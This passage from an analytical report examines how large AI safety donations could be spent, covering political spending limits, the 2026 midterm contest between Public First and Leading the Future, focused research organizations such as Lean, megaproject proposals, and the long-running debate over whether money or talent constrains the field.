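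| Gift to a candidate | $7,000 over a primary and general election | Anything the campaign needs |
| Company PAC | $5,000 a year | Small gifts to candidates |
| Super PAC | None | Election advertising, independent of the candidate |
| 501(c)(4) group | None | Lobbying, issue ads and some election work |
| 501(c)(3) charity | None | Research and education, with a little lobbying |
| Ballot measure committee | None | Campaigns for or against a proposed law |

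Charities that want a clear limit on lobbying can choose one based on their spending. This limit is capped at $1 million a year, which a charity reaches with a budget of $17 million. A charity ten times that size has the same limit, so larger grants to research groups do little to increase lobbying.

### Which donors can pay for politics

The tax rules for private foundations in effect keep Good Ventures out of campaigns and lobbying, but Moskovitz and Tuna can still spend their personal money on politics. In 2016 they committed about $20 million to helping Democrats defeat Donald Trump.

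Much of the new Anthropic money has similar limits. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out lobbying and political giving for the Public Benefit Fund's shares. Staff pledges and the company's match go to charities, which cannot take part in election campaigns. The shares, pledges and match make up about $136 billion of the $248 billion that founders, staff and the company have promised.

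The founders' own wealth has no such restriction. They have pledged $112 billion of about $140 billion, so they could spend the other $28 billion on politics and still keep their pledge. One per cent of that $28 billion would be $280 million, more than twice what the two main AI networks spent on the midterms. Political spending on this scale therefore depends more on a few rich individuals than on the field's usual funders. Foreign citizens who are not permanent US residents cannot give to American elections, which probably excludes Jaan Tallinn, who is Estonian, and some of the AI companies' staff.

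### The two networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation under a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It has one super PAC for each party and a nonprofit arm that can run issue ads without naming its donors, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

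Two former members of Congress set up Public First Action a few months later to oppose it, according to CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*. This 501(c)(4) group and its linked super PACs make up the Public First network. Anthropic gave the group $20 million in February to promote transparency rules, export controls on AI chips and regulation of the most immediate dangers, such as AI-enabled biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). It gave another $20 million in July and said then that neither gift could be used to influence an election (Anthropic, 2026).

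Many news reports had assumed that Anthropic's first gift would pay for campaign ads. The company disclosed the restriction on using the money to influence elections only after a journalist asked whether the gift complied with the ban on election contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*.

The restriction may limit campaign spending less than it seems to. Lawyers usually read the tax rules as letting a 501(c)(4) spend just under half its money on elections, so if Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost as much of other donors' money on campaigns. Anthropic employees also gave $5.3 million of their own money to AI-related political groups and candidates, including $1 million from Dario Amodei to Public First's super PAC.

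### The 2026 races

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Position on AI rules | Stricter safeguards | Light national rules that override state laws |
| Midterm spending | Over $63M, by its own count | At least $54M |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
| Spending on the Bores primary | About $15M for him | About $8M against him |

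The spending and election totals come from Bloomberg's post-election report, published by NDTV Profit as *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that counted only $79 million of AI super PAC spending, across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' own totals may include issue ads and state races that the tracker leaves out.

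Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed election filings a week before the vote and found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on the one Bores entered.

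Bores, who co-wrote New York's main AI safety law, ran for a Manhattan seat in the House. He came second to Micah Lasher even though Public First, which supported him, outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation.

A donor can judge a race like this by multiplying three things:

value of a race = chance that the money changes the winner × difference between the candidates on AI × value of one more ally in Congress

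In the Bores race the second term was small. Public First may have had other reasons to spend, since legislators elsewhere would notice if the author of an AI law lost his career over it. Leading the Future wanted them to notice. Yet Leading the Future lost support because of its victory. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and the network's only named Democratic donor distanced himself from it.

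In November, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Public First's affiliates also backed several losing Republicans. Two Democrats they backed, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, had written major state AI laws and won House seats. Democrats did well across the country, so these results cannot show how many votes either network moved.

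### What campaign money buys

In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections. Most voters had already chosen a party. Campaigns did change votes in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can rely less on party labels.

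Television ads can have a large but brief effect on voter support. In the 2006 race for governor of Texas, researchers persuaded Rick Perry's campaign to randomize where and when it ran about $2 million of advertising. His support rose in places that saw the ads, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week. A donor could keep ads on the air, but would be paying repeatedly for the same votes.

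The same limits apply to spending on a primary candidate whom few voters know. A super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a researcher on pandemics and AI policy, in a May 2022 Democratic primary in Oregon. Flynn, who had never held office, won about 18 per cent of the vote, half the share of the winner, state legislator Andrea Salinas. The super PAC spent roughly $800 per vote for Flynn.

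On the same day, Valerie Foushee, a state senator and the super PAC's candidate in North Carolina, won her primary with about a tenth as much of its money. The comparison suggests that money helps an established candidate more than it can make up for a missing local record, although two races are too few to be sure. Bankman-Fried had talked of spending up to $1 billion on the 2024 election, but later said that once voters had heard a campaign's message, the campaign could do little more.

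Spending can also influence politicians after they win. In an experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman had an advocacy group ask congressional offices for meetings and randomly varied whether it revealed that the attendees were donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet people identified as donors. But access does not guarantee agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

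### Why blocking a law is easier than passing one

Lobbying studies often find high returns from small effects. Karam Kang's 2016 study of energy companies found that their lobbying barely changed a policy's chance of becoming law but still earned an average return of over 130 per cent, because the policies were worth so much to them. Similar reasoning can justify safety lobbying. A $50 million campaign that raises the chance of a good federal law by one percentage point is worthwhile if the law does more good than $5 billion of ordinary safety grants. However, both the change in probability and the value of the law are hard to estimate with much confidence.

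The better-funded side in a policy dispute does not reliably win. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington for four years and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. Most of the policies did not change, which favoured those defending the status quo.

Leading the Future's spokesman made a similar point after the midterms when he said that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. But a federal law that overrides the states, which his own network wants, would usually need 60 votes too. Public First can win that fight by blocking a bill, and money is probably most useful to it there. Getting Congress to pass new safeguards would be much harder.

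Public attention also changes what lobbyists can achieve. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper found that business groups usually got their way on corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan when voters paid little attention, but lost much of their advantage when voters took an interest. Voters are now taking more interest in AI. In exit polls, 56 per cent called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Much of that interest came from the fight over data centres, which safety donors did not start.

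### The case for spending billions

A post from the blog The Counterfactual, republished on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the most direct case for large political budgets. It argues that research cannot absorb billions of dollars because too few people do it, whereas film studios, advertisers and campaigns already know how to spend such sums. It adds that without laws, AI companies can ignore whatever safety researchers discover.

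It proposes spending billions on media and coalition-building to turn broad support for regulation into votes and calls to Congress, and billions more on lobbying and elections. In a spring Yale poll, 24 per cent of voters rated AI an important issue, compared with 84 per cent for the cost of living. *The AI Doc*, the field's largest film project, sold about 64,000 cinema tickets, by the blog's estimate. A major studio film costs $200–300 million to make and market, and Barack Obama's 2012 campaign cost $1.1 billion.

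These examples show that the money can be spent on politics, but absorptive capacity also requires that each extra dollar do enough good. The lobbying gap is a useful test. The Counterfactual says the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm spent $310,000. Those figures are the blog's own. Much of the industry's lobbying surely concerned matters other than safety, but matching all of it would cost about $100 million a year.

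Elections could absorb more. If donors found 50 primaries in every two-year cycle that were each worth spending as much on as Public First spent on Bores, they would spend $750 million per cycle, or $375 million a year. That estimate is generous, since few primaries have two viable candidates who differ much on AI. Even so, $375 million is only a fifth of the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects donors to give to AI safety in 2026.

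Ballot measures are a larger outlet, because roughly half the states let citizens vote directly on proposed laws and campaigns can persuade more people in these votes. Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million in California in 2020 to keep their drivers classed as contractors, and won. Two years later, gambling companies and Native American tribes together spent more than $400 million on rival sports betting measures in the state, and voters rejected both. An AI measure would have to be well drafted, because legislatures in some states cannot easily amend a law that voters have passed.

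Mass media can absorb almost unlimited spending, so donors should find out early whether it works. One reader of The Counterfactual's post suggested asking a funder for $1 million to run trials for six months, then returning with a plan for $100 million. A trial could show ads in randomly chosen cities and compare how many people call their representatives there and elsewhere. Few research grants can be tested so quickly. But the trial should also check for effects months later, given what happened in Texas.

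Most of the ads that the AI super PACs ran in 2026 dealt with public safety and the cost of living and left out AI, according to Exame's *Anthropic, do Claude, dobra aporte eleitoral para US$ 40 milhões* (2026). Brad Carson, who helps to run Public First, said that AI was not voters' first concern. Such ads may elect a sympathetic candidate, but they do nothing to make voters care about AI.

### Backlash and escalation

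Heavy spending can turn voters against the candidates it supports. In Oregon, Flynn's rivals made his outside funding an issue and jointly condemned a second super PAC for backing him. Bores said after the midterms that siding with the worst of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). Safety donors who work at AI companies could face the same charge. Critics already say that Anthropic wants regulation to hold back its competitors, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026). A much larger campaign paid for with Anthropic shares would make that criticism easier to believe, even if the donors were sincere.

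Opponents can also respond with more money. Public First Action itself raised $20 million in ten days in late June, around the time of the Bores primary. Its organizers attributed the surge to anger at pro-AI spending, as reported in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Economists often describe such contests with a simple formula:

share of influence = own spending ÷ (own spending + opponents' spending)

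If Public First spent $63 million and Leading the Future spent $54 million, Public First's share would be 54 per cent. If Public First doubled its budget and Leading the Future did not respond, its share would rise to 70 per cent. If both doubled their budgets, they would spend another $117 million and the share would still be 54 per cent. Raising Public First's budget to $1 billion against an unchanged opponent would give it 95 per cent, but the last few hundred million dollars would add very little. In this model, spending billions is useful only if the other side does too.

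The AI safety field's political opponents could spend more. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to political causes in this cycle, mainly to Republicans, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. But Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent, which suggests that unpopularity limited it more than a lack of money. It plans to spend again in 2028.

### Parties, staff and finished bills

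A law that needs 60 votes in the Senate usually needs votes from both parties. Public First supports candidates from each, but its Republicans did worse than its Democrats this year, and its donors lean Democratic. The seven candidates who received the most from Anthropic's staff, according to the tracker, are all Democrats. If voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, Republicans who now favour some safeguards may find it politically risky to say so. Giving more to Republicans would help only if the field can find credible ones to support, and grantmakers have already struggled to find good right-of-centre groups to fund.

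Members of Congress who want to regulate AI also need a draft bill, answers for the agencies that would enforce it, and staff who can defend the details in committee. Wiener and Rutinel have done this work in their states, but most new members have not. Anthropic has published its own proposal, under which governments could check companies' safety claims and block dangerous models, but a sponsor accused of doing one company's bidding would also want an independent draft.

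A hundred more policy specialists at $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year, less than half of what Public First spent on the midterms. Advertising agencies cannot supply these specialists, who would have to understand both AI and how legislation passes. Employers told MATS in 2025 that technically strong candidates for policy jobs often didn't understand how legislation passes.

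## Focused research organizations and megaprojects

Research funders cannot buy ready-made services as political campaigns do, so they look for projects that can use $50 million from a single grant. Placing $2 billion a year would take 40 such grants, or about 1,100 of the average size that Coefficient Giving made in 2025. But few organizations are large enough to take $50 million at once. Ransohoff calculated that $50 billion a year, which is within the range she expects from AI fortunes, would fully fund 5,000 groups the size of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that spends about $10 million a year.

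### A research team with an end date

A focused research organization (FRO) is a nonprofit with a full-time team, one technical goal and a planned end. It takes on work that is too large for a university lab and not profitable enough for a company, such as cutting the cost of mapping a brain. The idea came mostly from brain-mapping researchers at MIT, according to MIT Media Lab's *Former MIT researchers advance a new model for innovation*.

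The founding memo, *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (Rodriques and Marblestone, 2020), asked the US government to set up 16 focused research organizations for about $1 billion. Each would get $25–75 million over five to seven years, roughly ten times a typical academic grant. A chief executive would run each organization like a start-up, and funders would renew its funding only in exceptional cases. At the end, it would publish or license its results and pass the work to a company, a larger public project or a permanent facility.

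*Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, a 2022 comment in *Nature*, gave a range of $20–100 million for a focused research organization. After starting several, Marblestone and Gamick (2025) described smaller ones in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, with 10 to 30 staff and $20–50 million over three to seven years. At the midpoints of the 2025 ranges, 20 people would spend $35 million in five years, or $350,000 each a year. That is only a little more than the $300,000 a researcher costs with overheads, so focused research organizations need almost as many people per dollar as ordinary research.

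Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick run Convergent Research, a nonprofit they founded in 2021 to start focused research organizations. Its *Get involved* page lists proposals that do not fit, including more money for a laboratory's existing work and a building of 20 excellent researchers who each follow their own ideas. The page also advises against tackling a field's hardest problem directly when a tool might help everyone working on it. These rules would exclude much alignment research, which is exploratory and has no agreed specification to build to.

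### What the first dozen have produced

Convergent has raised almost $400 million from more than 30 funders. It has launched ten organizations in the United States and, in April 2026, two in Britain. The money raised averages about $33 million per organization and roughly $80 million a year for everything Convergent does. That is less than the $100 million a year that a single project must be able to spend to meet the usual definition of a megaproject.

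The results so far are mainly tools and datasets. In an interview published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Team Science needs Teamwork* (2025), Marblestone listed a 27-fold improvement in the cost-performance of measuring proteins, the largest map of how drugs interact with their targets, and new brain implants in human studies. He said a few of the organizations had become permanent nonprofits, and he expected the first big commercial spin-outs soon. These claims all come from the people who run the programme. Samuel Rodriques, who proposed the model with Marblestone, called it "still an experiment, or really many experiments" in the same interview.

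Marblestone and Gamick are more open about management problems. They copied their milestones from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which writes numerical targets into its contracts. But the teams could not predict the right targets years ahead, so they now keep a fixed long-term goal and revise the nearer ones several times a year. Convergent now recommends executive coaches and early hires with industry experience, because some founders struggled to make quick decisions or manage a growing staff. It also tries to secure as much of the budget as possible at the start, because raising more money midway proved hard.

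Convergent's early survey found perhaps 100 to 200 problems across all of science that suit a focused research organization. At $20–50 million each, solving all of them would cost $2–10 billion. The upper figure is less than a tenth of what Anthropic's founders have pledged.

Good teams are harder to find than money. Convergent and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious science, invited proposals on several of ARIA's subjects, including mathematics for safe AI. They received over 90 proposals, and five teams joined a six-month residency, including one working on hardware for governing AI. ARIA chose two of the five for its main funding, according to Shah's *One year of Activation Partners* (2026). BriefGlance's *UK Unveils New Frontier for Science with ARIA-Backed Research Hubs* (2026) gives their budgets as £14 million and £7 million.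 One team maps connections in living brains and the other builds tools for ecology, so the call produced no AI safety organization.

### Lean

The portfolio's clearest success, Lean, is closer to AI safety. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft in 2013. He and Sebastian Ullrich set up the Lean FRO in 2023, with a five-year mission to make Lean self-sustaining.

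*Report from the FRO* (Breitner 2025) names about 20 people on the Lean team two years later. Alex Gerko, who founded the trading firm XTX Markets, had just given the team $5 million, and another $5 million to a separate group that maintains Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. If each of the 20 costs $300,000 a year, the team costs $6 million a year, and Gerko's gift to it would last about ten months. The best-known focused research organization therefore probably spends less than a tenth of what a megaproject would.

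Marblestone says Lean has underpinned a new industry of AI systems for mathematics, including companies worth over $1 billion. The organization deserves only part of the credit, because Lean already had ten years of development and an active community. The success is also mixed for a safety donor, because the same software can both prove that a program is secure and help AI companies train more capable models.

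Lean FRO replaced its yearly plans with six-month ones in September 2026 because the field was changing too quickly. It has also decided not to build a debugger for now, since AI agents are increasingly good at finding and fixing bugs. Lean FRO could change course easily because its goal was broad, whereas a team hired to build that debugger would have had more trouble.

### The search for megaprojects

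Effective altruists started looking for much larger projects in 2021, when Moskovitz's and Bankman-Fried's fortunes were growing faster than the movement could spend them. Benjamin Todd argued that most of its projects were designed to use up to about $10 million a year and that it needed some that could use $100 million. Someone then asked for ideas on the Effective Altruism Forum, and people suggested shelters in which some of humanity could survive a catastrophe, worldwide monitoring for new pathogens, better protective equipment, and paying leading mathematicians to work on alignment. Another suggestion was to buy a coal mine so that survivors of a collapse would have fuel to rebuild.

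Pathogen monitoring came closest to being built. SecureBio's detection project grew out of the same interest. Its $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation is large for the field but far below $100 million a year. The mathematicians waited until 2026, when Coefficient gave Tsimerman his first $10 million. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that many people cited as a model, started in 2019 with $55 million over five years, or $11 million a year.

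The largest sums of the period went into assets. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues put about $500 million into Anthropic in 2022, mostly because they expected a return. FTX's bankruptcy managers later sold the stake for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. An effective altruist charity spent about £15 million on Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, to host conferences, and put it up for sale two years later. Buying a building takes very few people, so it was easy to fund and did little to relieve the shortage of researchers.

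The shortage of people explains most of the gap between the ideas and the results. At $300,000 per person, a research organization needs about 330 staff to spend $100 million a year. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the AI safety field had only about 400 people in 2022, so a single megaproject of that size would have needed about five-sixths of them, or hundreds of recruits from outside the field.

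Critics of the search also objected to looking for projects that would be large from the start, because successful organizations usually grow large after doing well at a smaller size. MATS, for example, began with five fellows and $250,000. But it took several years to become a large programme, and a donor who thinks powerful AI is three years away would rather not wait that long.

### What AI safety could build

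There are now more concrete options for AI safety, and several already have a price.

| Project | What the money buys | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditing | Staff and compute to test companies' models | METR runs on a $36M grant |
| Secure hardware and verification | Chips that can prove how their owners use them | $20–50M in all, if it fits the FRO format |
| Formal methods | Tools for proving that software is safe | £59M for ARIA's programme, mid-2024 to 2027 |
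| Large interpretability group | 30 researchers and 100 H100s | About $12M a year |
| State testing institute | Government staff, compute and grants | About £66M a year in Britain |
| Alignment organization | A new institution, Resolution | $160M from Coefficient |

The interpretability figure uses this November's rental price for the chips. Resolution is the only entry in the table that could become a megaproject, and only if it spends its grant in about 19 months.

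Suppose donors and governments funded five auditors at $20 million a year each, five hardware or formal methods groups at $10 million each, five interpretability groups at $12 million each, and two more institutes the size of Britain's. Together they would cost about $390 million a year, a fifth of what Manifund expects donors to give in 2026. If three quarters of that went to staff, they would need nearly 1,000 people, almost as many as worked at all the self-described safety organizations in late 2025.

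Governments may soon compete for the same founders. The US National Science Foundation has announced up to $1 billion for independent research teams that would each get $10–50 million a year, and AI is one of its priorities. *NSF experiments with new kind of science funding* reports that applicants must be able to make research and staffing decisions within days, which would rule out most full-time academics.

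### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is the largest organization in the field to be built quickly. The British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it that June. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the government gave it its present name in February 2025. It had about 30 technical staff by spring 2024 and more than 100 in 2025, when its budget was about £66 million a year.

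The UK AI Security Institute took about two years to reach 100 technical staff, under unusually good conditions. It had funding before it had a team, and the prime minister's support helped it persuade AI companies to let it test models before release. It could pay technical staff up to about £145,000, well above normal civil service rates, and it recruited in London, where Google DeepMind is based. A private foundation could match those salaries but probably couldn't get the same access to unreleased models.

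The institute's initial £100 million did not speed up hiring proportionally. Thirty people at £250,000 each cost £7.5 million a year, so the institute was short of staff rather than cash during its first year. The early commitment was still useful, because few senior researchers would have left a company for a team with one year of funding.

### How fast an organization can grow

Growth changes who does the work. If staff numbers grow by a share *g* in a year and a share *d* of the original staff leave, then

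share of staff with less than a year's experience = (g + d) ÷ (1 + g)

If a tenth of staff leave each year, people hired within the past year make up 28 per cent of an organization that has grown by 25 per cent, 55 per cent of one that has doubled and 70 per cent of one that has tripled. BlueDot grew from 6 to 20 people in six months, so at least 14 of the 20, also 70 per cent, had been there for less than half a year.

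Hiring takes time from a small group of experienced people. Suppose a team of 20 wants to double in a year, and each hire takes 100 hours of interviews and reference checks, then a fifth of an experienced colleague's time for six months. The 20 hires would take about three person-years, or 15 per cent of the team's time. If the five most senior people did all of this work, it would take 60 per cent of their time.

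Larger organizations also need layers of managers. If each manager has seven direct reports, an organization of 57 has three levels and one of 400 has four. An organization of 330, the size of a megaproject, needs nearly 50 managers. Groups of 10 to 30 people already told MATS that they wanted managers most. Focused research organizations stay within that size, which is probably one reason they can start so quickly, but even their founders needed coaching.

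The safety groups that received the largest grants used the money in different ways. In a 2025 talk, Manifund put Open Philanthropy's grants over two to three years at $60 million for MATS, $25 million for BlueDot and $25 million for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical research and runs events for researchers.

- MATS received $20–30 million a year. Stipends and compute for three cohorts of fellows cost about $16 million at its new rates, so it can pass much of the money on without a large permanent staff.
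- BlueDot received $8–12.5 million a year, but 20 employees at $300,000 each would cost only $6 million. It has to grow, or give more grants to its trainees, to use it all.
- FAR.AI received the same amount, enough for 28 to 42 people at $300,000 each if it spent everything on staff.

These figures say little about quality, though the share of MATS alumni working in the field has stayed fairly steady.

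### Large gifts without conditions

The best evidence on what happens when charities suddenly receive a lot of money comes from donations by the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott. She had given away about $19 billion by the end of 2024, mostly in single gifts that recipients could spend as they liked. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research nonprofit, surveyed several hundred of the recipients over three years and interviewed some of their leaders.

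Scott's median gift was $5 million, whereas the median grant from the large foundations the Center studies is about $100,000. A typical recipient had spent about $8 million the year before. Most recipients' leaders said the money had strengthened their finances and let them expand or improve their programmes. Some foundation staff had worried that recipients could not manage such sums or would face a sudden drop in funding when the money ran out, but few recipients reported serious trouble of either kind.

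This is encouraging, but the survey asked grateful recipients about their own organizations and had no comparison group. Scott's advisers had also chosen the recipients quietly after checking their finances and leadership, which mostly excluded groups likely to struggle. And $5 million over three years adds only about 20 per cent a year to a budget of $8 million. The study is therefore good evidence for giving established safety groups a fifth more each year with few conditions, but it provides little evidence about a group that triples, as BlueDot did.

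Scott's approach would also save grantmakers' time, since her team asked recipients for only a short yearly report. It suits safety groups with several years of results, such as METR or Redwood, better than new organizations, which have no record for an adviser to check.

### Risks of large units

A mistake is more expensive when the money goes to one large grant instead of many small ones. If a grantmaker judges correctly 70 per cent of the time, 28 separate grants of $1.8 million will probably include about 20 good ones. A single $50 million grant has the same expected value but a 30 per cent chance of failing completely. That risk may be acceptable for a funder making a hundred such grants, but less so if the recipient is the only group working on its subject.

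The FRO format depends on very few people. Marblestone and Gamick knew of no organization besides Convergent Research dedicated to starting FROs. Marblestone, who co-wrote the founding memo, was due to move from chief executive to an advisory role on 1 December 2026, according to Convergent Research's *A mission control for frontier technology*.

ARIA's experience shows the danger of committing early to one agenda. Its Safeguarded AI programme planned to give £18 million to one new nonprofit that would train AI systems to produce work with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA paid several teams to spend 3.5 months writing full proposals, then cancelled the award just before the October 2025 deadline. The programme's director explained in an interview with ARIA (2025) that AI companies' models were improving so fast that many of the planned capabilities would probably arrive anyway. He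 had thought it more likely than not that no team would win.

ARIA cancelled the award, and Ammann says in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million went to tools for checking proofs instead. The applicants lost months of work, but closing a nonprofit with 30 staff would have been a much greater loss. If ARIA had made the award a year earlier, it would have had to choose between closing such a nonprofit and paying for research that others were doing.

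Staged funding limits this loss. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, says it is giving two new AI laboratories about £8 million each at first and the rest after an assessment in autumn 2026. If a five-year, $40 million project has an even chance of becoming pointless after two years, paying $16 million first and the other $24 million only if the project is still useful cuts the expected cost to $28 million. Staged funding might put off senior recruits, so a funder could promise the team five years of salaries and keep the right to change the team's goal, which is close to what Lean has done.

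Large organizations are also hard to close, because hundreds of people depend on them and their founders and funders do not want to admit failure. A fixed end date makes closing the default, so somebody has to argue for continuing. Marblestone and Gamick also recommend agreeing in advance on tests that would justify stopping early.

An end date works less well for a project whose users still need it. Lean's five years end in mid-2028, and by then even more mathematicians and AI companies will depend on the software. A company, a government or the same donors will have to pay about 20 engineers to maintain it.

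## Whether money, people or ideas will be the limit

Lean will soon need more money, BlueDot needs more staff, and ARIA cancelled its new nonprofit because the research plan no longer looked worthwhile. People in the field disagree about which of these shortages will be most common when the Anthropic money arrives. Effective altruists have argued about this for more than ten years, and their answer has changed several times.

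### The argument over talent gaps

Early effective altruists had willing people but very little money. Benjamin Todd recalls in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* that 80,000 Hours staff started on about £15,000 a year. By 2013, with Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune behind GiveWell, Holden Karnofsky was calling it "a little bit money heavy and knowledge poor".

In *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (80,000 Hours, 2015), Todd argued that some causes need skilled people more than money, and gave AI safety as an example. He defined a cause as having a talent gap if one more paid worker with a certain skill would bring much more progress than a donation equal to their salary. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had judged that another $1 million would cover the remaining good proposals. Todd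 thought higher salaries would help little, because the skills took years to learn and few people were interested.

A field can contain both organizations that lack talent and organizations that lack money. EA Forum's *Talent vs. funding constraints* illustrates the difference with two organizations of ten people. One has $5 million a year but has spent a year failing to find anyone suitable to hire. The other has less than $1 million and cannot afford the good candidates who write to it.

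80,000 Hours surveyed 37 leaders for *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). They rated their organizations 2.8 out of 4 for shortage of talent and 1.5 for shortage of funding, and would typically have given up more than $1 million in donations to get the right senior person three years earlier. When the Centre for Effective Altruism repeated the questions in 2019, 33 people gave much the same ratings. Operations, the most needed skill in 2018, had fallen to sixth place, so a particular shortage can ease within a year. Apart from shortages of talent and funding, the most common complaint was a lack of time to manage and train new people.

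Both surveys mainly asked established organizations, which had already found funders. The surveys left out founders who had failed to raise money, so the results probably understate the funding gap. Others objected that the answer differs by cause. *EA doesn't have a talent gap* suggested that donations were the better way to help poor people, while animal groups had more need of workers.

80,000 Hours partly conceded the point in *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, which advised people to name the missing skill, such as managing a nonprofit of under 50 people, because "talent gap" wrongly suggested that any able person could fill it. Several organizations in the 2018 survey had reported a shortage of neither money nor talent, and 80,000 Hours thought they might lack managers or a clear enough plan.

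The money committed to effective altruism grew much faster than the movement. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing*, Todd estimated in 2021 that donors had committed about $46 billion and were giving away $420 million a year. Committed money had grown by 37 per cent a year since 2015, while the number of committed people had recently grown by 10–20 per cent a year. Todd illustrated the surplus, which he called the "funding overhang", with "semi-made-up numbers". Employing 30 per cent of 7,500 people at $100,000 each would cost $225 million a year, but $50 billion could pay out $1 billion a year indefinitely, leaving an overhang of $775 million a year. He also warned that FTX could easily lose 80 per cent of its value in a crash.

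In May 2022 Will MacAskill was still citing FTX's success as the main reason to expect more money, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022). Within a year expectations had reversed. Sempere (2023), in *EA no longer expanding empire*, blamed the fall in the stock market as well as FTX and predicted that causes would start to compete for funds. Open Philanthropy raised its bar for funding.

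Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, the latest survey, found shortages of both money and people. In it, 25 leaders estimated how much more their organizations could spend in a year before an extra dollar became less than half as cost-effective as their last dollar was at the time. The estimates from 11 organizations totaled $86 million. The same leaders would have wanted, on average, $1.45 million to leave a senior post empty and $272,000 to leave a junior one empty.

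These figures are rough. The leaders had 30 minutes for the whole survey, some found the questions too hard, and the question about empty posts did not specify how long they would stay empty. Most of the organizations support effective altruism in general, so the figures are weak evidence about a laboratory studying deception in AI models.

Each of these reversals began with a change in funding, which can multiply or disappear within a year, while the number of experienced people changes much more slowly.

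### How well money can replace people

Suppose an organization's budget rises tenfold but it cannot find any more suitable staff. It can still buy computing, advertising, assistants and outside services. How much that helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. With equal weights on money and people,

output = (½ × money^ρ + ½ × people^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

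If σ is 1, this becomes the square root of money × people. The table assumes that before the surge, one more worker was worth exactly as much as the money needed to employ them.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output after ten times the money | Value of one more worker afterwards, compared with their cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (needed in fixed proportion) | 1 times | No amount of money is enough |
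| 0.5 (weak substitutes) | 1.8 times | 100 times |
| 1 (moderate substitutes) | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.3 times | 3.2 times |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 times | Equal |

If σ is 0.5, unlimited money can at most double the field's output. If σ is 1, the money more than triples output, even though a worker is then worth ten times what they cost, which is a large talent gap by Todd's definition. So even if people are the limit, the money is not necessarily wasted.

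Nobody has measured σ for AI safety, and it must vary with the work. A political campaign can buy more television time with the same staff, but a mentor with ten times the budget still has the same number of hours. The value of σ matters less over time, because money can also be spent on training people. If the workforce triples, which would take about six years at its estimated growth of 21 per cent a year, ten times the money gives 4.6 times the output with σ at 0.5 and 5.5 times with σ at 1.

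### Money

Most people who say that money is still short mean money that can be spent now. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that a dollar spent in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot. It urged donors to act before the midterm elections, while candidates were forming their views on AI and able young people were choosing careers. The elections are over, but students are still choosing careers.

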